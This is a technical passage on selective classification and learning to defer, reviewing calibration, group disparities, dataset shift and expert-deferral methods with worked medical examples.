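Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image networks were underconfident on data similar to their training data. ConvNeXt, one of these networks, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively. Under a cost-based threshold, an underconfident model sends people cases that it should have answered. The ImageNet results also carried over poorly to medicine. On four sets of medical images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were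 old or new. A hospital therefore has to check its own model on its own images rather than assume that the model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Calibration on the cases the model keeps

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over all cases, but a selective classifier answers only some of them. In Pavlovic's example of nine pictures, the ECE was about 0.10. A rejector that kept only the three pictures with confidence above 0.8 would be left with the bin that had the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.20.

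Many rejectors use information other than the model's score, such as how unusual a scan looks. A model that is calibrated across all cases can then be miscalibrated on the cases the rejector keeps. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of lung cancer for each of 100 patients. The true risk is 40% for the 50 patients scanned on an old machine and 20% for the other 50, so the model is calibrated for the 100 together. If the rejector turns away the old machine's scans as unusual, the remaining patients have a 20% risk, but the model still reports 30%. This couldn't happen if calibration were perfect at every score and the rejector used only the score, because the rejector would keep either all or none of the cases with a given score.

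Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, used this effect by rejecting cases so that the remaining probabilities are more accurate. They were interested in settings where the probability matters more than the verdict. For a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer, "no cancer" is probably the right answer, but the doctor needs to know the risk.

Their method leaves the original model alone and trains a small separate network, the selector. It sees the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the case is, including its distance from the nearest training examples. The core of the training penalty is

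$$\sum_{i,j} (y_i - r_i)^2 \,(y_j - r_j)^2 \, g(x_i)\, g(x_j)\, k(r_i, r_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the stated risk for case $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the disease developed and 0 if it did not, $g(x_i)$ is the selector's score for keeping the case, and $k$ is large when two stated risks are similar. The selector pays most for keeping pairs of cases with similar stated risks and outcomes far from them. A further term stops it from rejecting everything.

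This penalty is an upper bound on the calibration error, so it isn't zero for a calibrated model. A patient whose true and predicted risks are both 50% contributes a squared difference of 0.25, whatever the outcome. The penalty therefore still somewhat favors selecting clear-cut cases.

To prepare the selector for unfamiliar data, Fisch and colleagues trained it on simulated changes. They randomly distorted photographs and, for lung scans, varied the weight given to each of the 33 hospitals in the data. They tested the lung selector on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had supplied no training data. Across photographs and lung scans, the method reduced calibration error on accepted cases, averaged over levels of coverage, by 18–25% compared with simpler rejectors. The lung results varied more from run to run. Reweighting hospitals can also simulate only differences that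 already exist among them.

Because cancer was rare in the lung test, an ordinary confidence threshold kept mostly patients with an estimated risk near zero and rejected a disproportionate number of those who later developed the disease. The trained selector's rejections were more balanced. The ordinary threshold withholds risk estimates from the patients for whom they matter most, which is a drawback if the aim is to give doctors those estimates but may be welcome if a good radiologist reads every rejected scan.

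### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

The same problem appears on a larger scale in a study of intensive care patients. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to detect 25 conditions from health records, chest X-rays or both. Each condition affected between 6% and 45% of the patients in the training data. The main combined model, MedFuse, turned each source into a list of numbers and classified the two lists together. As the rejection threshold tightened, the model withheld more predictions, starting with those with the highest entropy, which for a yes-or-no question are those closest to 50%.

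The study used two measures of how well the scores separate patients with the condition from those without it. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is higher when the model finds patients who have the condition with few false alarms, and guessing gives the share of patients who have it. The selective versions summarise each measure over a range of coverage levels.

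MedFuse had the best average AUROC of the basic models, 0.739, compared with 0.681 for records alone and 0.654 for X-rays alone. With selective prediction, its average AUROC fell to 0.705 and its AUPRC from 0.449 to 0.396. Results differed widely between conditions.

| Condition | Patients affected | AUROC | Selective AUROC | AUPRC | Selective AUPRC | Positive-class ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
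| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.685 | 0.789 | 12.1% |
| Congestive heart failure | 31.0% | 0.792 | 0.842 | 0.625 | 0.703 | 24.1% |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 10.8% | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.609 | 0.648 | 41.6% |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8% | 0.855 | 0.676 | 0.485 | 0.198 | 47.1% |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.432 | 0.075 | 50.6% |

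The ordinary ECE did not reveal the problem, since it was only 0.88% for acute cerebrovascular disease. Lechuga López and colleagues therefore calculated ECE separately for patients with and without each condition. For MedFuse, it averaged 49.2% for patients with the condition and 8.9% for those without it. In all three combined models they tested, a higher ECE among patients with the condition was associated with worse selective prediction across conditions. They concluded that the models were overconfident about rare conditions and therefore rejected the wrong cases.

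The correlation is real, but this explanation is doubtful. The positive-class figure covers only patients who had the condition, and even perfectly calibrated probabilities can score badly on it. Gastrointestinal bleeding affected 7.1% of patients. A model that gave every patient a 7.1% risk would have an ordinary ECE of zero, but its stated risk would be 92.9 points too low for patients who were bleeding and 7.1 points too high for the others. The records-only model's actual figures were 91.6% and 6.9%, with an ordinary ECE of 0.58%. A calibrated model that could barely distinguish the two groups would produce roughly these figures.

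Selective prediction can also fail when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The model gives 900 patients a 4% risk, and 36 of them have the disease. It gives the other 100 a 44% risk, and 44 of them have it. Both risks are below 50%, so the model predicts "no disease" for everyone and is right for 92% of patients. Because 44% is closer to 50% than 4% is, abstaining on the most uncertain tenth removes all 100 of the higher-risk patients. Accuracy on the remaining patients is 96%, but AUROC drops from 0.74 to 0.50 because they all have the same score.

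A high positive-class ECE, then, predicts problems largely because it identifies conditions that are rare and hard to detect, where the patients most likely to be ill also have the most uncertain predictions. Conduction disorders fit this explanation. They are about as rare as diabetes with complications, but MedFuse detects them with a much higher AUPRC, so more of the affected patients probably get scores high enough to pass the threshold.

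Temperature scaling left the average selective AUROC unchanged at 0.705. Giving rare positive cases more weight in training raised it to 0.764 and the selective AUPRC from 0.396 to 0.532, even though the ordinary ECE worsened from 2.08% to 4.88%. The gains varied widely and were rarely statistically significant for individual conditions.

For a hospital whose model defers to doctors, the cases that no doctor reviews may matter more than the falling AUROC. In the example of 1,000 patients, the doctors receive 100 files that contain 44 of the 80 cases, which is a good use of their time, but no doctor reviews the other 36 cases.

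### Groups on the wrong side of the average

On widening gaps between groups, Ruggieri and Pugnana cite *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). Its experiments used five datasets of photographs, texts and X-rays in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

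Abstention raised average accuracy on all five data sets, but it did not always raise the accuracy of the worst group. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the model had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the model was wrong more often about people in this group when it was more confident.

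Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Their confidence scale starts at 0 for a coin toss and reaches 1 at a stated probability of 88%. A threshold of 1 removes every case with a margin between −1 and 1. The accuracy on the remaining cases depends on how much of the group's margin distribution lies above 1 and how much lies below −1. The table shows three hypothetical groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

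| Average margin in the group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Share still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.3 | 61.8% | 71.4% | 33.9% |
| −0.3 | 38.2% | 28.6% | 33.9% |

Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetrical curves of this general kind, abstention always helps a group with accuracy above 50% and always hurts one below 50%. Real margins can be lopsided, however, and on the chest X-rays the worst group's accuracy rose and then fell as coverage dropped.

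A group that gains can still fall further behind, as the first two rows show. To test whether abstention was even-handed, Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but removed cases without regard to group. The real models did worse on the worst group. Jones and colleagues also proved that avoiding this result requires a high enough density of borderline cases, those with margins near zero, in the worst group. If the model is wrong on 40% of that group and 10% of everybody else, the density must be at least four times as high in the worst group. Their simulations seldom met this condition.

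They tested a remedy applied during training, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together at full coverage. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on all five data sets, though small gaps between groups remained on two. The method requires each person's group to be known during training, and a hospital may not have recorded it.

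O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* that classifiers with a confidence threshold abstain most on small subgroups, because they have too little data on them to be confident. In a standard set of census records, 37% of non-white people belonged to clusters of at most 25 people with identical recorded traits, compared with 9% of white people. But Jones and colleagues' results show that a neural network can also be confidently wrong about a poorly served group.

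O'Neill and Costello's classifier uses evidence from broader groups to classify people in small ones. It abstains when the data rule out both answers, as when exactly 50 of 100 identical people have the trait. It was more accurate than ordinary classifiers on all three data sets they tried, but only on the subgroups it answered for. It requires data in categories, so it can't take a scan as direct input. They cite other work from 2024 that balances abstentions across groups. Equal abstention rates don't guarantee equal accuracy, so a hospital has to check both.

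### A new hospital, scanner or population

A change in how common a disease is can make a confidence threshold unreliable, even if the disease looks the same on a scan. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, then used at one where 30% do. The true odds of disease are now about 3.9 times the model's estimate. A scan that the model clears with 95% confidence has a true risk of 17% instead of 5%, but it still passes a threshold of 0.9.

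The change also makes the ranking by confidence wrong. A scan that the model classifies as diseased with 90% confidence now has a 97% probability of being diseased, so it should rank above the cleared scan instead of below it. If the new hospital knows its own rate of disease, it can correct both problems by multiplying the model's odds of disease by the same factor.

No such formula corrects for a new scanner, because the scanner changes the images themselves. Hekler and colleagues found that unfamiliar images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. For the newer, underconfident networks, this partly cancelled the original error and often improved calibration. Temperature scaling could then make calibration worse. On the two most severe levels of image corruption, it raised the ECE of a network called EVA by 0.018 and 0.034. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar limit for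 models that classify satellite images. A temperature fitted on clean images left one model's ECE under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at about 0.40. Setting the threshold by coverage does not solve the problem, because *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that the ranking of cases also got worse on cancer slides from a new hospital.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured how a change in the data affects a cost-based threshold. They tested on trivia rather than patients, using Chow's rule with a confidence threshold $\tau$ of 0.65 or 0.85. A right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and an abstention scores zero.

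Researchers trained a selector to judge the answers of the language model Qwen3-14B and calibrated it on 500 questions from the TriviaQA collection. With the selector, the model answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions and got 14.5% of those wrong. Using its own calibrated confidence instead, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. The researchers then applied both methods, unchanged, to 500 questions from NQ-Open. The selector still did better than the model's own confidence, but averaged over the two thresholds, both scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. Some of the loss may come from the grading, which could mark a valid answer wrong if it was missing from the reference list.

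Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on what helps. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, they trained 420 models on eight tasks. Four were medical, with changes such as new mammography scanners, different tissue stains and different disease rates. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data. Averaging several models also improved calibration on both, and worked best under shift when each model was calibrated first.

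For a single model, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data. But better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Ordinary calibration may therefore be better for a hospital that expects to keep its scanner and patient population. If the hospital is about to replace its scanner, it has reason to accept somewhat worse probabilities until then.

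## The learning-to-defer framework, 2018 to 2020

A hospital with perfectly calibrated scores could still defer the wrong scans to a radiologist, because the scores give only the model's chance of error. Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same penalty $c$. Suppose the radiologist misreads 10% of scans overall, but 2% of one kind and 30% of another. With $c = 0.1$, the hospital defers any scan the model has more than a 10% chance of misreading, so it defers too few of the first kind and too many of the second. Learning to defer replaces the constant with the expert's chance of error on each case.

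### A cost that depends on the expert

Madras and colleagues, who presented their paper at a conference in 2018, wrote down a single loss for the model and the decision-maker together. With $g$ again 1 for a case the model keeps and 0 for one it passes on, the loss is

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\, g(x_i)\,\ell(y_i, a_i) + \bigl(1-g(x_i)\bigr)\,\ell(y_i, b_i) \,\Bigr]$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer, $a_i$ the model's prediction, $b_i$ the decision-maker's and $\ell$ the penalty for a bad prediction. If the decision-maker's penalty is the same on every case, the second term becomes a fixed price for each rejection. Chow's problem is therefore the special case in which the expert is equally reliable everywhere.

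Madras and colleagues use a network with two outputs, a prediction and a probability of passing the case to the decision-maker. For each training case, a random draw with that probability determines whether the model or the decision-maker answers, and the loss includes the penalty for that answer. Training therefore makes passing more likely on cases where the decision-maker does better than the model. They also found it helpful to keep the passing decisions from influencing the classifier's training, so that the classifier would remain a good predictor by itself.

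They tested the method on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending, and on health insurance records. Data on real decisions were hard to get, so they simulated the decision-maker with a second neural network that had access to one fact the model lacked. For the defendants, this fact was whether the person had gone on to reoffend violently, which no judge could know in advance. With it, the simulated decision-maker had an error rate of 24%, compared with 29% for the model.

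In another test, they made the decision-maker inconsistent by reversing each of its answers about younger defendants with 30% probability. This left it less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two still outperformed either alone. The model deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the decision-maker was still reliable, and roughly the first 40% of deferrals improved the system's accuracy. For a model that learned to reject with a fixed penalty for each rejection, the first 10% of rejections helped little more than the last 10%.

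Thresholds on the model's score couldn't have produced this result, because a younger and an older defendant with the same score would be treated the same way, even though the decision-maker is reliable for only one of them.

### Comparing two chances of error

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, had real doctors' judgments to work with. The doctors had graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that results from high blood sugar. The question was whether each patient needed to see a specialist. Their triage method has four steps:

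1. Train a classifier on the photographs, ignoring the question of who will handle which case.
2. Train one small network to predict the classifier's errors and another to predict the doctors' errors.
3. For each photograph, subtract the classifier's predicted chance of error from the doctors'.
4. Give the classifier the photographs with the largest differences and the doctors the rest.

The training photographs had no settled diagnosis, and many had only one grade. The network meant to predict doctors' errors therefore learned to predict their disagreements instead, using photographs with at least two grades. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that a photograph is difficult, but it misses photographs on which every doctor makes the same mistake.

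On a smaller set of photographs with diagnoses that several doctors had settled by discussion, individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the classifier about 4%. The doctors were less likely than the classifier to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs, so the best division of the work reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

Some of the improvement came from extra readings. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of doctors' readings constant, so when the classifier handled two-thirds of the photographs, three doctors could read each of the others. A hospital that used triage to cut its doctors' hours would lose this part of the gain. The true result may also be slightly worse than 3.5%, because they chose the best division using the same photographs on which they measured the result.

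Ranking the photographs by the classifier's uncertainty alone beat both full automation and the doctors. Predicting both the classifier's and the doctors' errors did better, and ranking by the true difference in error rates did much better still. Raghu and colleagues concluded that better predictions of these errors might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

They also looked for photographs that the classifier could safely handle even if its errors counted for far more than a doctor's. When they ranked the photographs by predicted difference in error, the classifier made no mistakes on the first 44%. On another set with less reliable reference grades, this share was only 10%, because two errors ranked near the top in one of three training runs. Finding no errors in a group of cases is encouraging but doesn't guarantee an error rate for new patients.

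### The system loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag put the problem in the form that much of the later work uses. Let $h(x)$ be the classifier's answer, $m$ the expert's answer and $y$ the truth. The system loss is

$$L(h,g) = E\Bigl[\, g(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \ne y] + \bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\,\mathbf{1}[m \ne y] \,\Bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is simply the share of cases that the system gets wrong, or 4.4% for the hospital in the first example.

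As before, let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability that case $x$ belongs to category $k$. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the expert is right on a case that looks like $x$ to the model. The optimal rule is to defer when

$$q(x) \ge \max_k p_k(x)$$

and otherwise to answer with the most probable category.

The proof takes each case separately. If the model keeps the case and answers $k$, it is wrong with probability $1 - p_k(x)$, so its best answer is the most probable category, whatever the rejector does on other cases. If the model defers, the system is wrong with probability $1 - q(x)$. The system loss is an average over cases, so choosing the option with the smaller chance of error on every case gives the lowest possible loss.

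The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, so $q(x)$ can exceed the accuracy of even the best possible classifier based only on $x$. The rejector doesn't have the history either, so $q(x)$ is an average over all patients whose scans look the same.

The table compares this rule with Chow's for three kinds of case.

| Case | Model's top probability | Expert's chance of being right | Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$ | Optimal rule |
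|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | Defer | Keep |
| B | 0.92 | 0.97 | Keep | Defer |
| C | 0.85 | 0.90 | Defer | Defer |

In case A, the model has low confidence but should answer, because the expert is less likely to be right. In case B, the model has high confidence but should defer, because the expert is more likely to be right. The two rules agree only in case C.

Suppose the hospital has 100 cases of each kind. The model alone would get 237 of the 300 right, and so would Chow's rule, because its gain on C cancels its loss on A. The expert alone would get 242 right, and the optimal rule 247. Any threshold on the model's confidence that defers B also defers A and C, so the best a threshold can do is get 242 right by sending every case to the expert.

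The margins in this example are only five percentage points. If the model overstated its confidence by six points, a rejector that compared the stated numbers would wrongly keep B and C. If the hospital overestimated the expert by six points, it would wrongly defer A. The rule therefore needs accurate probabilities for the expert as well as for the model.

### Deferral as an extra category

The true probabilities are unknown, so a network has to learn the rule from examples. Each example consists of a case, its true category and the expert's answer. Training can't minimise the system loss directly, because a small adjustment to the network usually leaves the number of errors unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust next. Mozannar and Sontag instead treated deferral as one more category and trained the network with a version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

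For $K$ categories, the network produces $K + 1$ raw scores: $z_1$ to $z_K$ for the categories and $z_\perp$ for deferral. The formula given earlier for temperature scaling, with $T = 1$, turns these scores into positive shares, $s_1$ to $s_K$ and $s_\perp$, that add up to 1. If the deferral share is at least as large as every other share, the system defers. Otherwise it answers with the category that has the largest share. The surrogate loss for one training example is

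$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log s_\perp$$

The first term rewards a large share for the true category, and the second, which applies only if the expert was right, rewards a large share for deferral.

Suppose a scan shows a tumour and the network's shares are 0.6 for "tumour", 0.1 for "healthy" and 0.3 for deferral. If the radiologist misread the scan, the loss is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51, and the network can reduce it only by raising the share for "tumour". If the radiologist read it correctly, the loss is 1.71, and its lowest possible value is 1.39, with half of the total on "tumour" and half on deferral. One scan that the radiologist read correctly therefore can't tell the network whether to answer or defer. What decides this is how often the radiologist is right on similar scans, as the proof of consistency shows:

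1. Consistency allows the network to be any function at all, so it can choose the best shares for each $x$ separately.
2. For a given $x$, average the loss over the possible true categories and expert answers. Category $k$ is the true one with probability $p_k(x)$, and the deferral term counts with probability $q(x)$. The average loss is
$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) \log s_k \;-\; q(x) \log s_\perp$$
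3. The weights in this sum add up to $1 + q(x)$. Setting the derivative with respect to each raw score to zero gives shares in proportion to the weights:
$$s_k = \frac{p_k(x)}{1+q(x)}, \qquad s_\perp = \frac{q(x)}{1+q(x)}$$
4. All the shares have the same denominator. The largest category share therefore belongs to the most probable category, and the deferral share is at least as large exactly when $q(x) \ge \max_k p_k(x)$. This is the optimal rule.

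In case C above, with two categories, the weights are 0.85, 0.15 and 0.90. Dividing each by their sum, 1.90, gives shares of 0.447, 0.079 and 0.474. The network defers because the third share, which represents deferral, is the largest. Dividing 0.474 by the remaining 0.526 recovers the expert's 0.90, but Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that this calculation can give values above 1 for trained networks.

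The loss is also convex in the raw scores, so it has no misleading local minima in them, though it can still have some in the weights of a deep network. With base-2 logarithms, it is never smaller than the error it replaces.

The same construction works when some errors are worse than others. If option $k$ has cost $c_k$ on a training example and $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of any option, the loss becomes

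$$-\sum_k (c_{\max} - c_k) \log s_k$$

with deferral again among the options. Minimising this loss leads to the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a scan has a 20% chance of showing a tumour. On scans like this, the radiologist misses 5% of tumours and raises a false alarm for 30% of healthy patients. The model's best answer by plain error count is "healthy", which is wrong 20% of the time, while the radiologist is wrong 25% of the time, so the model should keep the scan. If a missed tumour counts as nine false alarms, the model's best answer is "tumour", with an expected cost of 0.80. The radiologist's expected cost is 0.33, so the model should defer.

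Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that Raghu and colleagues' method, which compares two separately learned confidences, is also consistent. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, both methods lead to the optimal rule. They prove that a multi-category version of Madras and colleagues' loss is not consistent, because it compares the expert's chance of error with the entropy of the model's probabilities instead of the model's chance of error. If the model gives two categories probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its chance of error is 10%, but the entropy is about 0.33. An expert with a 20% chance of error would therefore get the case, although the model is more likely to be right.

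### Why a limited model should specialise

The argument for training the classifier and rejector together is strongest when the classifier can't learn everything. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw straight boundaries. The expert is perfect on the larger group, where the classifier can't separate healthy patients from ill ones, partly because doing so requires information that only the expert has. In the smaller group, a straight line separates healthy from ill well. A classifier trained on all the patients fits a compromise between the groups and may fail in both. It is better to fit the classifier to the smaller group and have the rejector send the larger group to the expert.

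The classifier's own accuracy can be misleading. Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 patients are in the group that the expert reads perfectly, and that the rejector can tell the groups apart.

| Classifier | Accuracy on the expert's 600 | Accuracy on the other 400 | Accuracy alone | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Specialised | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

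A developer who chose between the classifiers by testing them alone would pick the wrong one.

To encourage specialisation, Mozannar and Sontag multiply the first term of their loss by a weight $\alpha$ whenever the expert is right. With $\alpha = 0$, the network learns the categories only from cases the expert got wrong. The consistency guarantee holds only when $\alpha = 1$.

They tested this on 200 randomly generated two-group problems with linear models. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 raised system accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over comparing two confidences, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 9.1. It did about as well as a method that had access to the group labels. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1, the advantage disappeared because the model was still being fitted to patients it should have left to the expert. The consistent version of the loss therefore failed to produce a specialised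 model in the situation that motivated it. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) later showed that such methods can fail even when a linear classifier and rejector could together make no errors.

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) worked out how much system accuracy a developer can lose by training the classifier before the rejector. For some data and some expert, the loss is at least $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the classifier's VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which that type of classifier can assign every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines in a plane have $d = 3$, so their worst-case loss is at least 25 percentage points. The loss is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. When the classifier is much more flexible than the rejector, specialising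 the classifier therefore adds little accuracy, although it may still need to defer.

Experiments using real people's answers provide some support for the argument. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) compares two approaches, one that trains a model first and then decides when to ask a person, and one that trains both parts together. The data were galaxy photographs that volunteers had sorted into five classes and lymph node slides that pathologists had checked for breast cancer under time pressure. The paper scores each approach by its number of errors plus a penalty for every question put to a person.

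On the galaxies, joint training of models that estimated the value of asking a person reduced this total by an average of 39% for a one-layer network and 9% for two-layer networks. On the slides, the reduction was 4.5% for a one-layer network and close to zero for a two-layer network with 50 units per layer. Joint training tended to help more when missed cancers counted double. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since joint training helps most when a model must make some errors and training can influence where they fall.

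Wilder and colleagues also found that 68% of the pathologists' errors were on 10% of the slides. On those slides, joint training reduced the model's error rate from 29% to zero. The model made more errors on the other slides, including ones that the pathologists almost always read correctly, and the overall measure improved by only 2%. The study had only 127 slides with pathologists' answers, so the drop from 29% to zero amounts to about four slides.

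### Tests with mostly simulated experts

Mozannar and Sontag simulated most of the experts in their experiments. For CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, their simulated expert was always right on the first five and guessed at random on the rest. With only 2,000 training photographs, system accuracy was 70.12% using their loss and 62.33% using Raghu and colleagues' method, which compares two confidences.

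They took a more realistic expert from CIFAR10H, which adds the answers of about 50 online workers for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. Drawing one of these answers at random for each photograph simulated an average person, with an accuracy of 95.22%. They used half of the photographs to train a separate network to predict when this person was likely to be wrong, and kept the other half for testing. The network's predictions then stood in for the missing answers on the 50,000 photographs that the workers had not labelled. The system's accuracy was 96.29% with the new loss and 95.09% when it compared two confidences.

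| Experiment | Method | Coverage | Accuracy on kept cases | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 training photographs | Two confidences | 72.9% | 59.0% | 62.33% |
| | Surrogate loss | 35.9% | 71.5% | 70.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 training photographs | Two confidences | 72.1% | 92.5% | 92.52% |
| | Surrogate loss | 71.4% | 95.4% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR10H | Two confidences | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.09% |
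| | Surrogate loss | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.29% |

Mozannar and Sontag attribute the large gap with 2,000 photographs partly to their method needing only one network instead of two. But their system also deferred 37 more of every 100 photographs to the expert, and it got about eight more right. That is a clear improvement if the expert's time is free, but otherwise a fair comparison would hold coverage constant. Coverage is nearly equal in the results with 50,000 photographs, where the advantage is 0.9 percentage points.

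On CIFAR10H, the comparison method was slightly less accurate than the average person working alone, while the surrogate loss was about one percentage point more accurate than that person and deferred only half of the photographs. However, the workers had labelled the photographs without any model involved, so the test doesn't show how people behave when a system sends them only its difficult cases. The doctors and volunteers in the studies by Raghu and colleagues and by Wilder and colleagues also worked without a model, so those studies have the same limitation.

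Consistency was not always an advantage on CIFAR-10 either. The inconsistent version with $\alpha = 0.5$ did better than the consistent one at every level of expert skill except the highest, where both were perfect. Comparing two confidences also beat the consistent version, by 98.05% to 97.70%, when the expert had mastered nine of the ten categories. Mozannar and Sontag's adaptation of Madras and colleagues' method almost never deferred unless the expert had mastered at least eight categories. Its network eventually fitted the training photographs almost perfectly, which made the model look better than the expert everywhere.

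For chest X-rays, they simulated radiologists whose accuracy depended on whether the image showed a support device. One was always right when a device was present and right 70% of the time otherwise. Across five conditions, the surrogate loss raised the best AUROC by 0.016 to 0.043 over the two-confidence baseline. With a radiologist who was right 70% of the time on every image, the improvement was at most 0.010. Learning about the expert helps most when the expert's skill is uneven. But a real radiologist's weaknesses are probably harder to learn than a rule that depends on one visible object.

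Mozannar and Sontag's test on hate speech shows that higher system accuracy can come with greater unfairness. They used 24,783 tweets labelled by people as hate speech, offensive or neither, and measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English than other harmless tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally reliable on both groups of tweets. When they combined the two by comparing confidences, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 93.2%, but the gap rose to 0.449. With the surrogate loss, the gap was 0.294, still larger than for the classifier alone.

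An even-handed expert can widen the gap between groups because the rejector determines which errors the expert can correct. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 48% of harmless tweets in African-American English and 25% of other harmless tweets. If it is confident when it wrongly flags the African-American English tweets but unsure when it wrongly flags the others, it defers mainly the others. The expert might then cut the 25% to 3% and leave the 48% unchanged, widening the gap from 23 to 45 percentage points. A platform that checked its classifier and moderators separately would miss this effect.

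## Estimating when the expert is right, 2022 to 2026

The optimal rule for deferring a scan compares the model's chance of being right with the radiologist's. A hospital knows only whether each was right on past scans, so the rejector has to use estimates of both chances.

### The cost of a wrong allocation

Let $p(x)$ be the true chance that the model's answer to case $x$ is right and $q(x)$, as before, the expert's. Let $\hat p(x)$ and $\hat q(x)$ be the estimates. Suppose the expert is the better choice, with $q > p$, but the estimates have the opposite order, so the model keeps the case. The chance of a right answer is then lower by

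$$q - p = (q - \hat q) + (\hat q - \hat p) + (\hat p - p) \;\le\; |q - \hat q| + |\hat p - p|$$

The term $\hat q - \hat p$ can't be positive, because the rejector assigned the case to the model. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the two estimation errors, and the same argument applies when the rejector wrongly defers a case. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar step in a longer proof that also allows for the model choosing the wrong category.

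Estimation errors therefore matter only where the model and the expert are about equally good. Suppose both estimates are within three percentage points of the truth. The rejector can choose the wrong reader only on scans where the model's and the radiologist's chances of being correct differ by six points or less. If 200 of 1,000 scans are that close, wrong allocations lose at most 12 correct readings on average. If the radiologist reads a scan correctly 98% of the time and the model 60%, the scan still goes to the radiologist even when the estimate for the radiologist is 20 points too low.

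These are errors on individual scans, which nobody can measure, because each scan yields only a right or a wrong reading. Developers can measure calibration, which averages over all the scans with the same estimate. For the expert, it requires that

$$\Pr\bigl(m = y \mid \hat q(x) = c\bigr) = c$$

for every value $c$, where $m$ is again the expert's answer and $y$ the truth.

### Why calibration is not enough

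Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of the scans in one half of a dataset and 65% in the other, while the model is right on 75% in each half. The rejector can't distinguish the halves, so for every scan it estimates an 80% chance that the radiologist is right.

| | First half | Second half | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Model right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| System right, with a constant estimate of 80% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
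| System right, with the best rule | 95% | 75% | 85% |

The constant estimate is perfectly calibrated, since the radiologist is right on 80% of all scans. Because 80% is more than 75%, the rejector defers every scan and the system is right on 80%. The best rule defers only the first half, which makes the system right on 85%.

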